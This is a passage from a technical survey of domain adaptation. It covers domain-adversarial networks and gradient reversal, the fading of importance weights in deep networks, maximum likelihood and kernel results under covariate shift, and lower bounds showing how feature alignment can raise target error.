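Nicolas Courty and colleagues made two additions to this approach. One spreads the transport plan out slightly, which makes it much faster to compute. The other uses the source labels to penalise plans in which source points from different classes send probability to the same target point. This helps keep each class together, but it cannot ensure that a source class is matched to the same class in the target data.

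### Domain-adversarial networks

Ganin and Lempitsky took the domain classifier from the theory and made it part of the network in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended the work and used the name DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network. A DANN has a feature extractor, with parameters θ_f, that turns an input into features. A label predictor, θ_y, predicts the label from those features, and a domain classifier, θ_d, predicts from the same features which domain the input came from.

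Let L_y be the label loss, minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Let L_d be the domain loss, minus the log of the probability that the domain classifier gives to the correct domain. With n labelled source examples, indexed by i, and n′ unlabelled target examples, indexed by j, the objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = (1/n) Σ_i L_y(i) − λ { (1/n) Σ_i L_d(i) + (1/n′) Σ_j L_d(j) }

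The goal of training is a saddle point, where θ_f and θ_y minimise E and θ_d maximises it. Because of the minus sign, maximising E over θ_d makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising E over θ_f makes the labels easy to predict and the domains hard to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues note the resemblance to generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier trained to tell its output from real images.

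With a step size μ, the updates for a single example are

θ_f ← θ_f − μ ( ∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f )

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ λ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

These are ordinary gradient descent steps except for the minus sign before λ in the first line. Standard software would add the two gradients, which would make the domains easier to separate. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. It has no parameters, so programmers can add it to almost any network.

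For example, suppose a target input has a single feature z = 1, and the domain classifier computes the probability of "target" as the logistic function of u·z, with u = 2. The probability is 0.88, and the gradient of the domain loss is −0.24 with respect to z and −0.12 with respect to u. Gradient descent raises u, which makes the domain classifier more confident. Without the reversal layer, it would also raise z. With λ = 1, the layer turns −0.24 into +0.24, so the feature extractor lowers z towards 0, where the classifier gives each domain a probability of 0.5.

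In the image experiments, one pass of the training loop goes as follows.

1. Let p be the fraction of training completed. Set the step size to μ = 0.01 / (1 + 10p)^0.75 and the alignment strength to λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1.
2. Draw 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images.
3. Run all 128 through the feature extractor.
4. Run the source features through the label predictor and compute the label loss.
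5. Run all the features through the reversal layer and the domain classifier and compute the domain loss.
6. Send both losses backwards through the network. The reversal layer multiplies the domain gradient by −λ before it reaches the feature extractor.
7. Move every parameter a step against its gradient, with momentum of 0.9, which carries over part of the previous steps.

The domain classifier trains with λ = 1 throughout, so that it learns as fast as the label predictor. For the feature extractor, λ starts at 0 because the domain classifier's early signals are mostly noise, then reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. When training ends, the developer discards the domain classifier and uses the feature extractor and label predictor to label the target data.

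Ganin and Lempitsky connect the domain classifier to the target-error bound. If the classifier is flexible enough to represent every disagreement between two label predictors, and training makes it as accurate as possible, its accuracy gives an upper limit on the discrepancy. Both conditions are hard to verify in a real network. Ganin and Lempitsky also say that, under covariate shift, making the feature distributions similar would make target accuracy equal to source accuracy. That requires P(y|features) to be the same in both domains. Covariate shift in the original inputs does not guarantee this if the features merge inputs that have different labels.

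It is hard to choose λ without target labels. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier, used it to label the target inputs, trained a second classifier on those labels to adapt from target to source, and measured its error on held-out source data. In the 2014 paper, Ganin and Lempitsky suggested looking for a low source error and a high domain-classifier error, which generally accompanied successful adaptation. This check covers the source error and the discrepancy but cannot detect a large joint optimal error.

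### DANN's original results

Ganin and colleagues used image networks that are small by today's standards and compared their method with a handful of others. The table gives target accuracy in per cent. Subspace alignment is an older method that lines up the main directions of variation in the two domains. Ganin and colleagues chose its most important setting by its score on the target test data, which favours that method.

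| Source and target | Source-only | Subspace alignment | DANN | Trained on target labels | Share of gap DANN closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) to the same digits over colour photographs (MNIST-M) | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56% |
| Computer-generated numbers to photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 86.7 | 86.4 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9 | 59.3 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43% |
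| Computer-generated traffic signs to photographs (GTSRB) | 79.0 | 81.7 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46% |

DANN improved on the source-only baseline in all four cases, by 4 to 24 points. Subspace alignment fell slightly below the baseline on the house numbers, which Ganin and colleagues attribute to information lost when the method reduces the number of dimensions.

The size of the gains is uncertain, however, because the 2014 paper reports different numbers for the same four experiments. On SVHN to MNIST, for example, the source-only model scored 59.2% and the adapted model 71.1%, a gain of 12 points instead of 19.

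On Office, a collection of photographs in 31 categories, the networks were pretrained on a large image collection. DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% with Amazon product pictures as the source and webcam pictures as the target. Between webcam and digital-camera pictures, where the source-only model already scored above 96%, the gains in the two directions were 0.3 and 1.4 points. Target accuracy fell slightly late in training while source accuracy kept rising, although the fall was much larger without the domain classifier.

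The gains on text were smaller. Ganin and colleagues tested twelve pairs of Amazon product categories with 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat the same network without adaptation on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two, but average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method, based on how often it won and not on the size of its gains.

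On the same reviews, Ganin and colleagues also trained on features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct corrupted inputs. These features raised the plain network's average accuracy to 80.3%, a far larger gain than DANN's, even though they made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw word counts did. Adaptation can therefore improve without a lower discrepancy. This fits poorly with the theory but does not refute the inequality, because an upper bound can rise while the error falls. Adding DANN to these features lowered the discrepancy and raised accuracy by about one more percentage point.

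The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports the criticism that a single domain classifier aligns the two domains only as wholes and does not use the clusters within them, such as classes. When the domains start far apart, their features can overlap without each digit's features matching those of the same digit in the other domain.

DANN failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained only on MNIST's handwritten digits recognised about 25% of SVHN's photographed house numbers, compared with about 10% for guessing, and adaptation did not improve on that. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the result differs from SVHN to MNIST because of the features each network has before adaptation. SVHN is more varied, so a network trained on it already mixes the two domains to some extent, while one trained on MNIST keeps them well apart. Ganin and colleagues knew of no unsupervised method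 that could adapt from MNIST to SVHN.

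## New doubts about weighting, 2018 to 2026

Importance weighting is simpler to implement than domain-adversarial training, which adds a second classifier to a neural network and reverses its gradient. The programmer only has to multiply each example's loss by its weight, and by 2018 researchers often did this when training networks to estimate treatment effects or learn from logged decisions. Shimodaira's theory gave a reason to doubt that it would help. Weights matter when a model can't avoid errors, because they influence where it makes them. But a large network can usually fit every training example, and practitioners often keep training after it has.

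### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 17 weightings of the loss, going by factors of two from 256:1 in favour of cats, through equal weights, to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They set each unequal ratio by scaling down the loss on the less favoured class. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), ran each setting from nine random starting points, and recorded the share of images that each network classified as dogs.

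Early in training, the weights had a strong effect on this share. By the end, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and the share, whether they tested the networks on cats and dogs, on the other eight classes or on random noise. On average, 82% of the 17 settings also gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. Still, they suggest that the weights had little lasting effect.

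The same thing happened with BERT, a language model trained further to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. People normally train BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, but with the most extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, so someone who stops at the usual point would still see an effect from the weights. In a test with all ten image classes, where one class counted for more or less than the others, weights that matched this difference improved accuracy early in training, but the benefit then wore off.

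Three common additions to training differed in whether they preserved the weights' effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared parameters, preserved part of it, but dropout, which switches off half of the hidden units at random during training, did not. After 1,000 epochs, the weights still affected a residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, but only if it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain the batch normalisation result. They were also uneasy about the L2 result, because it makes the strength of the correction depend on the size of a penalty unrelated to the shift.

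When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training images, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, even when they weighted the loss to make up for the missing images. They suggest discarding examples as an alternative to weighting when there are plenty of data. This resembles Zadrozny's rejection sampling and likewise leaves fewer examples for training.

These experiments weighted examples by class, so they are about label shift. The weights may have had nothing to correct, since a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the class proportions. To address this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels at random. An ideal classifier trained on these labels should respond strongly to the weights. With a weight of 256 on dogs, it would call every image a dog, because 0.05 × 256 is far more than 0.95. The trained networks hardly responded, because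 they had memorised the flipped labels too.

A small follow-up, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that weighting had an effect early in training on CIFAR-10. Weighting corrected for class imbalance in traditional models but made no difference to deep networks. In the paper's covariate-shift experiment, the networks generalised poorly with or without a shift, so we can learn little about weighting from it.

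### Why the weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton based their explanation on a theorem that Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved for unweighted linear classifiers. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the classifier's output. The margin z = y f(x) is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), is close to e^(−z) when z is large. The argument assumes that the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters gets every training example right.

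1. Doubling the parameters of a linear classifier that gets everything right doubles every margin and lowers every loss. No finite parameters minimise the loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them.
2. As the margins grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss. If two examples have margins of 10 and 20, the first has about 22,000 times the loss of the second. Once both margins have doubled, it has about 485 million times the loss.
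3. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the closest examples, and the boundary moves towards the one that keeps them as far away as possible. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the same one that a hard-margin support vector machine finds.
4. A weight w turns e^(−z) into w e^(−z), which equals e^(−(z − ln w)). The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. For a weight of 256 the reduction is 5.5, and it becomes negligible as the margins grow.

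Suppose there are only two training examples, a negative one at x = 0 and a positive one at x = 1 with weight w. The classifier is f(x) = a(x − t), with steepness a and threshold t. The total loss is approximately

e^(−at) + w e^(−a(1−t))

and for a given steepness it is lowest at

t = ½ − ln w / 2a

Without weights, the best threshold is always in the middle. With w = 256, it is 0.22 at a steepness of 10 and moves back towards the middle as the steepness grows, reaching 0.47 at 100 and 0.497 at 1,000. L2 regularisation and early stopping keep the steepness finite, so the threshold stays away from the middle. Dropout probably did not help because it does not penalise large parameters.

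Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument for the case where the weights are whole numbers. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and duplicating a point does not move the maximum-margin boundary.

### Training of finite length

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the weighted version of the result. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for any weights between 1/M and M, where M is a fixed number. After t steps, the distance from that direction is at most a constant times

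( log n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M ) / ( γ* log t )

Here γ* is the maximum margin, n is the number of examples, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights, scaled to add up to one, and p*, the importance of each example in the support vector machine's solution. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, so it takes a million steps to fall to half its value at 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how soon the weights will stop mattering in practice.

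Training converges faster when the divergence between the weights and p* is smaller. The values of p* are large for examples near the boundary, while importance weights are large where target inputs are common relative to source inputs, and there is no general reason for these to be the same examples. If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect how the classifier fits the part of the data it cannot separate.

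The result for neural networks is weaker. With an L2-type penalty that shrinks to zero, the margin converges to its maximum size whatever the example weights. But two networks with the same margin can have different decision boundaries, so this does not prove that networks trained with different weights make the same predictions.

Xu and colleagues also give an upper bound on a network's target error, with two main terms. The first is the importance-weighted share of training examples whose margin, measured after scaling the parameters to a fixed size, is below a chosen value γ. The second shrinks as γ grows and depends on the number of examples only through the effective sample size. If training gives large weights to the examples that matter most in the target, they will tend to have large margins, which makes the first term smaller. This supports using weights when training has finite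 length, but the evidence consists of an upper bound and simulations with a network of five hidden units.

They also tried learning the weights together with the classifier. In their simulation, the learned weights were related to the margins at first but later became constant. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes a related problem in networks that estimate importance weights from their own features, where the weights and the features depend on each other. In 2020, Tongtong Fang and colleagues proposed updating the two in turn.

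### Losses with a polynomial tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues agree that weights fade under cross-entropy, but they blame the loss and not the size of the network. Their alternative behaves like cross-entropy for small margins, and for margins above a switching point it becomes

1 / ( z − constant )^α

With this loss, doubling all the margins divides every loss by about the same factor, so distant examples continue to affect the result. In the example with two points and α = 1, the total loss for large margins is about 1/(at) + w/(a(1−t)), which is lowest at t = 1/(1 + √w) whatever the steepness a. A weight of 256 puts the threshold at 0.06 and keeps it there however long training lasts. In general, gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction θ that minimises the sum of w_i / (margin of example i)^α, so the direction depends on the weights.

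Wang and colleagues then study a label-shift problem with far more dimensions than examples. The training set has τ times as many positive as negative examples, and the target has equal numbers. The importance weight for a negative example would be τ, but under their theorem it should be about τ³. The examples hardly overlap in so many dimensions, so an example's margin z grows in proportion to the total contribution its own gradient has made to the classifier. With the loss 1/z and a weight of w, that contribution is proportional to w/z². This makes z³ proportional to w, so a negative example's contribution grows only as w^(1/3). The two classes contribute equally when w^(1/3) = τ, so for an imbalance of 10 to 1, the weight should be about 1,000.

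When the weights are raised to a power above 1, the target error tends to zero as the problem grows, provided the two class centres are far enough apart. The maximum-margin classifier has a target error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. The power is above 1 because the loss function weakens the effect of the weights. Shimodaira had used a power below 1 to reduce noise.

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on real images with two training sets. The first had 5,000 images of cats and 500 of dogs, and they trained on 80% of these. The second had 3,255 photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour, in which the rarest combination of hair colour and sex appeared 33 times. The test sets were balanced. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Stronger weights" are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces.

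| Training | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, polynomial tail | Faces, cross-entropy | Faces, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Usual weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Stronger weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Usual weights, stopped early | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Stronger weights, stopped early | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

In the first three rows, the networks fit all their training data. Weights raised accuracy under the polynomial tail and lowered it slightly under cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. But on the animals, the new loss with the usual weights scored 60.4%, no better than unweighted cross-entropy at 60.5%, so all of the gain over ordinary training came from the stronger weights. On the faces, stopping cross-entropy training early raised accuracy more than switching to the new loss did. The table has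 no unweighted network that stopped early, so we cannot tell how much of that improvement came from the weights.

With more careful tuning, the polynomial loss reached 67.3% on the animals with cubed weights, the strongest Wang and colleagues tried. A competing loss, which adjusts the network's outputs separately for each class, scored 58.6% with its recommended settings and 69.3% after they tried a wider range of settings. Tuning therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method. On the faces, accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 43.1% with weighted cross-entropy and 53.3% with the tuned polynomial loss. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1%, although this varied a lot between runs. Byrd and Lipton had also found that discarding data works where weighting fails.

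### Unweighted maximum likelihood at finite sample sizes

Restoring the effect of the weights is only worthwhile if the weights would improve the predictor. Shimodaira had shown that a correct model does best with uniform weights, but only for very large samples and only in comparison with other ways of weighting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. They consider the excess loss, which is the fitted model's target loss minus that of the true parameters. For a correct model with d parameters and n labelled source examples, they prove that unweighted maximum likelihood satisfies

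excess loss ≤ c · Tr( I_T I_S⁻¹ ) · log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n is large enough. Here c is a constant and Tr is the trace.

I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. Both average the second derivatives of an example's loss with respect to the parameters, I_S over source inputs and I_T over target inputs. I_S measures how much information a labelled source example gives about the parameters, so its inverse, divided by n, gives the variance of the estimate. I_T measures how much an error in the parameters raises the loss on the target. A shift is harmful when predictions on the target depend on parameters that the source data determine poorly.

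Ge and colleagues also prove that, for any method, there are true parameters for which the average excess loss is at least about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / 50n. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant and a logarithm, meaning that no method can improve on its worst case by more than those factors. Unlabelled target data cannot improve on this rate, because under covariate shift the inputs give no information about the parameters.

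Take a model with one parameter, y = βx plus noise of variance 1. The loss is ½(y − βx)² and its second derivative is x², so I_S is the average of x² in the source and I_T is the average of x² in the target. Maximum likelihood estimates β with a variance of 1/(n I_S), and an error of e in β adds e² I_T / 2 to the target loss. The average excess loss is therefore

I_T / ( 2n I_S )

If the source inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target inputs are Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, then I_S = 1 and I_T = 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. The ratio I_T/I_S is 4.25, compared with 1 for labels from the target, so 1,000 source labels are about as useful as 235 target labels.

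Weighting by the density ratio replaces I_T / I_S with E_S[w² x²] / I_T, which is 18.8 here. With weighting, the same 1,000 labels are only as useful as 53 labels from the target. When the model is correct, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the weighted ratio is at least as large as the unweighted one.

Unweighted estimation also works when the density ratio has no upper limit. If the target inputs instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the mean squared weight is infinite, which makes the variance formula for the weighted estimate infinite too. But I_T / I_S is only 4, so an unweighted fit to 1,000 source labels is as accurate as a fit to 250 target labels. This is because the model is a straight line through the origin, so a slope estimated from inputs near zero also applies far from zero.

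The guarantee applies only above a minimum sample size, which can be large. For logistic regression with d features and a shift of size r, this minimum grows as d⁴(1 + r⁶). With ten features and r = 1, that is 20,000 examples before constants, although Ge and colleagues say the threshold may be far from tight. A constant factor of 50 or more can also hide large differences between methods.

Ge and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, weighted maximum likelihood has an excess loss, relative to the best parameters in the model, of order Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) / n. G_w and H_w are the matrices K and H from Shimodaira's information criterion, calculated with the full density ratio as the weight. This result requires a bounded density ratio. The matching lower bound is narrower than the one for correct models, because they prove only that no method does better than weighting on one set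 of misspecified problems they construct.

Ge and colleagues argue that correct models are the relevant case today because large networks can represent almost any relation. But *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) places their result in the low-dimensional setting, and a network with more parameters than training examples is far from that setting. A network flexible enough to count as correct may therefore be too large for their result to apply.

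### Kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression is a better guide to flexible models, because its theory allows for unlimited parameters. It minimises the squared error plus λ‖f‖², a penalty on the function's complexity as measured by the kernel. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, Cong Ma, Reese Pathak and Martin Wainwright proved that unweighted kernel ridge regression is minimax optimal if the kernel model contains the true function and the density ratio is bounded. Ge and colleagues add in their summary that the penalty has to be chosen properly, and that plain unweighted fitting is provably suboptimal in this setting. A later method by Wang, which trains on labels predicted by a first model, achieves the same guarantee without requiring the size of the shift to be known.

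If the ratio is unbounded but its mean square is finite, Ma and colleagues do recommend weights, clipped at a threshold that grows as √n, and they prove that this is close to optimal. The theorem for maximum likelihood requires no weights even when the ratio is unbounded. The penalty probably explains the difference. A correct model with a few parameters can recover the true function everywhere from data in one region. A flexible model needs the penalty to control noise, but the penalty pulls the fitted function away from the truth, most of all where examples are scarce. In a finite sample, the penalised model therefore behaves like a slightly misspecified one, and weights influence where its errors fall.

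Gogolashvili and colleagues similarly note that giving example i a weight of w_i has the same effect as fitting it with a penalty of nλ/w_i, so an example with a small weight gets a strong penalty. They also calculate how much large weights can slow learning. If the density ratio is bounded, the error of the weighted predictor shrinks as n^(−r/(2r+s)), which is as fast as without any shift. Here r runs from ½ to 1 and is larger for smoother functions, and s runs from 0 to 1 and is larger for richer models. If the ratio is unbounded, the exponent can fall to r/(2r+1). With r = s = ½, halving the error takes 8 times as much data at the faster rate and 16 times as much at the slower one. Clipping the weights at a threshold that grows suitably with n brings learning as close as desired to the faster rate.

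In their simulations, the source inputs are centred on 0 and the target inputs on 1.5. With a Gaussian kernel and a smooth true function, unweighted regression did slightly better at the best setting of the penalty. Weighting did better when the true function was almost a step. With a linear kernel, weighting clearly helped even for the smooth function. The step result goes beyond their theorems. A Gaussian kernel can approximate any function, so both fits should reach the step with enough data, but weighting still helped at the sample size they used.

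### How wrong a model must be before weights pay

Under covariate shift, the case against weights is strongest when the model is close to the truth throughout the source. If no weight exceeds B, the squared misfit of any predictor on the target is at most B times its squared misfit on the source. In the earlier parabola example, the unweighted line has a source misfit of 0.189 and the largest weight is 4.5, so its target misfit cannot exceed 0.85. The actual target misfit was 0.488. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026), which treats filling in missing values as a covariate-shift problem, proves that the best fits for the two distributions converge as the model class becomes more expressive. A richer model can therefore replace weights, as long as there are enough data to fit it and the weights are not too large.

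This argument does not apply to label shift. If the classes overlap, a change in their proportions changes P(y|x), so even a perfect model of the source is wrong on the target. In that case, the fading of the weights' effect that Byrd and Lipton found does reduce accuracy on the target. A developer can prevent the fading with early stopping, an L2 penalty or a different loss function, or can discard examples instead of weighting them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, none of these methods was best in every case.

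Under covariate shift, we can estimate how wrong a simple model has to be before weighting improves its target predictions. In the one-parameter example with target mean 2, suppose the true relation bends slightly, so the best line for the source is no longer the best for the target. With n labels, label noise adds an average squared error of about 4.25/n to the unweighted line's target predictions and about 18.8/n to the weighted line's, in units of the noise variance. Weighting therefore helps if it removes a squared misfit of more than 14.5/n. This threshold is 14.5% of the noise variance with 100 labels and 1.5% with 1,000. The second figure corresponds to predictions that are typically off by 0.12 standard deviations of the noise.

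So a model that is very nearly right can still gain from weights when there are many labels. It is harder to tell whether a given model would gain. Weighted cross-validation could compare the two lines, but the mean squared weight in this example is about 15, so 1,000 held-out source labels are equivalent to only about 67 equally weighted ones, too few to detect such a small difference reliably.

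## Why alignment can raise target error, 2019 to 2020

Distribution alignment is meant to make the source error and the discrepancy small, but the target-error bound has a third term, the joint optimal error J. In 2019, three groups showed that aligning the features can make J large, and that in some cases this is unavoidable.

An encoder, the part of a network that turns inputs into features, could align the source and target feature distributions perfectly by outputting the same number for every input. Those features would contain no information about the label, so the source error would be high and training would not produce them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked whether alignment and a small source error together guarantee a small target error, and found a simple counterexample.

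### An alignment that creates a conflict

Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" labels every input correctly in both domains, so J is zero.

If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any measure of the distance between the two distributions is zero. Four inputs show the problem.

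| Domain | Input | Label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Target | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Source | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

A feature of 0.2 has label 0 in the source and label 1 in the target, so any prediction for it is wrong in exactly one domain. The same is true of every other feature value. The source and target errors of any predictor therefore add up to 1, so J has risen from 0 to 1, and a predictor that learns the source labels perfectly gets every target input wrong.

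The target-error bound holds before and after this step. If the class contains all interval rules, the discrepancy between the original source and target inputs is 1, because two rules that agree on the whole source can disagree on the whole target. For the best rule, the bound is 0 + 1 + 0 before alignment and 0 + 0 + 1 after it. Alignment has moved the penalty from the discrepancy, which developers can estimate, to the third term, which they can't.

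Covariate shift holds for the original inputs, since one rule labels both domains correctly. The encoder turns this into a conditional shift by mapping the inputs to features that have opposite labels in the two domains.

A slightly different encoder would have done no harm. If it maps each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1, the target features are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 1.2 now becomes 0.8, where the source label is also 1, and every target prediction is correct. The two encoders have the same source error and the same alignment, so a training objective built from those two quantities scores both equally.

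Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that the discrepancy and J generally move in opposite directions, and Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, restate the result. The discrepancy is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, while J is a minimum over classifiers. An encoder that merges inputs produces less detailed features and leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so the discrepancy cannot rise and J cannot fall. Bouvier and colleagues point out that alignment helps only if it lowers the discrepancy by more than it raises J, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

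Bouvier and colleagues also examined features with a low J by using the target labels to train a network to minimize J itself, with Amazon product pictures as the source and webcam pictures as the target. The features grouped the pictures by class, but the source and target pictures stayed apart within each group. In this case, the features that served both domains best were not invariant, though the evidence is a two-dimensional plot for one pair of domains.

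### Unequal class shares

A better encoder would have avoided the conflict in the interval example, but when class proportions differ between the two domains, any classifier that uses perfectly aligned features will make errors.

Suppose that 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients have a disease, and that the inputs make the diagnosis plain, so a single model could be right about everybody. Then a developer aligns the features perfectly. The predictor's output depends only on the features, so it must call the same share of patients sick in both domains. Call this share q. If the predictor calls 50% of the target patients sick when 90% are, it must be wrong about at least 40% of them. In general, an error rate is at least as large as the gap between the predicted share and the true one:

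ε_S ≥ |q − 0.5| and ε_T ≥ |q − 0.9|

| Share called sick | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

For any q, the two errors add up to at least 0.40. Training on source labels pushes q towards 50%, so all of this error falls on the target. Wu and colleagues prove that with zero source error and perfect alignment, the target error is at least the difference in class shares. In their example, half of the source pictures and a quarter of the target pictures show dogs, and the rest show cats. A network that aligns the two sets and classifies the source perfectly can be right about at most 75% of the target, because it has to label a quarter of the target pictures as dogs when they are cats.

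Alignment can raise target error because the label is evidence about the domain. If 90% of target patients and 50% of source patients are sick, guessing "target" for the sick and "source" for the healthy is right for 90% of target patients and 50% of source patients, or 70% on average. A domain classifier can therefore be right at least 70% of the time using any features that reveal the diagnosis. Adversarial training tries to lower that figure to 50%, which it can only do by removing some information about the diagnosis from the features.

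When alignment is only partial, the minimum total error is smaller. If the total variation distance between the feature distributions is δ, the predicted shares in the two domains can differ by at most δ, so the errors add up to at least 0.40 − δ. For example, when the best possible domain classifier is wrong 45% of the time, δ is 0.10 and the errors add up to at least 0.30.

### The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues

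Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using information theory. They measure the difference between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Its square root, written d here, is a proper distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

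Let Y be the true label, Z the features and Ŷ the label that the predictor computes from Z. The proof has four steps.

1. Toss a fair coin to pick a domain, then draw a feature from that domain. The divergence between the two feature distributions equals the information, in bits, that the feature gives about the coin. The prediction is a function of the feature, so it cannot give more. This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d(Z_S, Z_T).

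2. Go from the true source labels to the true target labels by way of the two sets of predictions:

d(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d(Ŷ_T, Y_T)

3. Within one domain, the divergence between true and predicted labels is at most the gap between their class shares, which is at most the error rate. So d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) ≤ √ε_S and d(Ŷ_T, Y_T) ≤ √ε_T.

4. Substitute these into the second step, and use the fact that √ε_S + √ε_T is never more than √(2(ε_S + ε_T)). Squaring then gives

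ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T) )²

provided that the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do. Better alignment makes d(Z_S, Z_T) smaller and the unavoidable error larger.

For the patients, the midpoint between 50% and 90% is 70%, and the divergence between the label distributions is 0.147 bits. With perfect alignment, the theorem's lower bound on the sum of the errors is half of this, or about 0.073, while the counting argument gave 0.40. Most of the difference arises in the third step, which replaces the gap in class shares with the smaller divergence. The fourth step halves the result. The gap in class shares therefore gives a better estimate of how much alignment will reduce accuracy.

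The argument applies to more methods than the original theorem covered. Zhao and colleagues note that it still holds if each domain has its own encoder, because the shared predictor still takes only the features as input. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes and to conditional domain-adversarial networks, in which the domain classifier receives the features multiplied by the network's class predictions. The argument still holds for these networks because the predictions are a function of the domain classifier's input.

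*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) applies the idea to training on several labelled domains at once and bounds the average error, weighted by domain size. This weighting can make the loss of accuracy look small. Suppose 90% of the examples come from a domain where 50% of patients are sick, and 10% come from one where 90% are sick. The counting argument gives a minimum average error of 4%, but a predictor that reaches it is right about everyone in the large domain and wrong about 40% of patients in the small one.

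### What the lower bound leaves open

The theorem gives a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors, so it implies a high target error only when the source error is low. A developer can easily check the source error on held-out source data.

It also does not compare the aligned model with a source-only one. The patient example assumed that a single model could be right in both domains. If the source-only model were wrong about 55% of target patients, an aligned model that was wrong about 40% would be an improvement, even if 40% were the lowest error it could reach. Digits occur in different proportions in SVHN and MNIST, yet DANN raised accuracy by 12 to 19 points in the original experiments on that pair. Unequal class shares limit the accuracy an aligned model can reach, and this limit causes negative transfer only if the source-only model already exceeds it.

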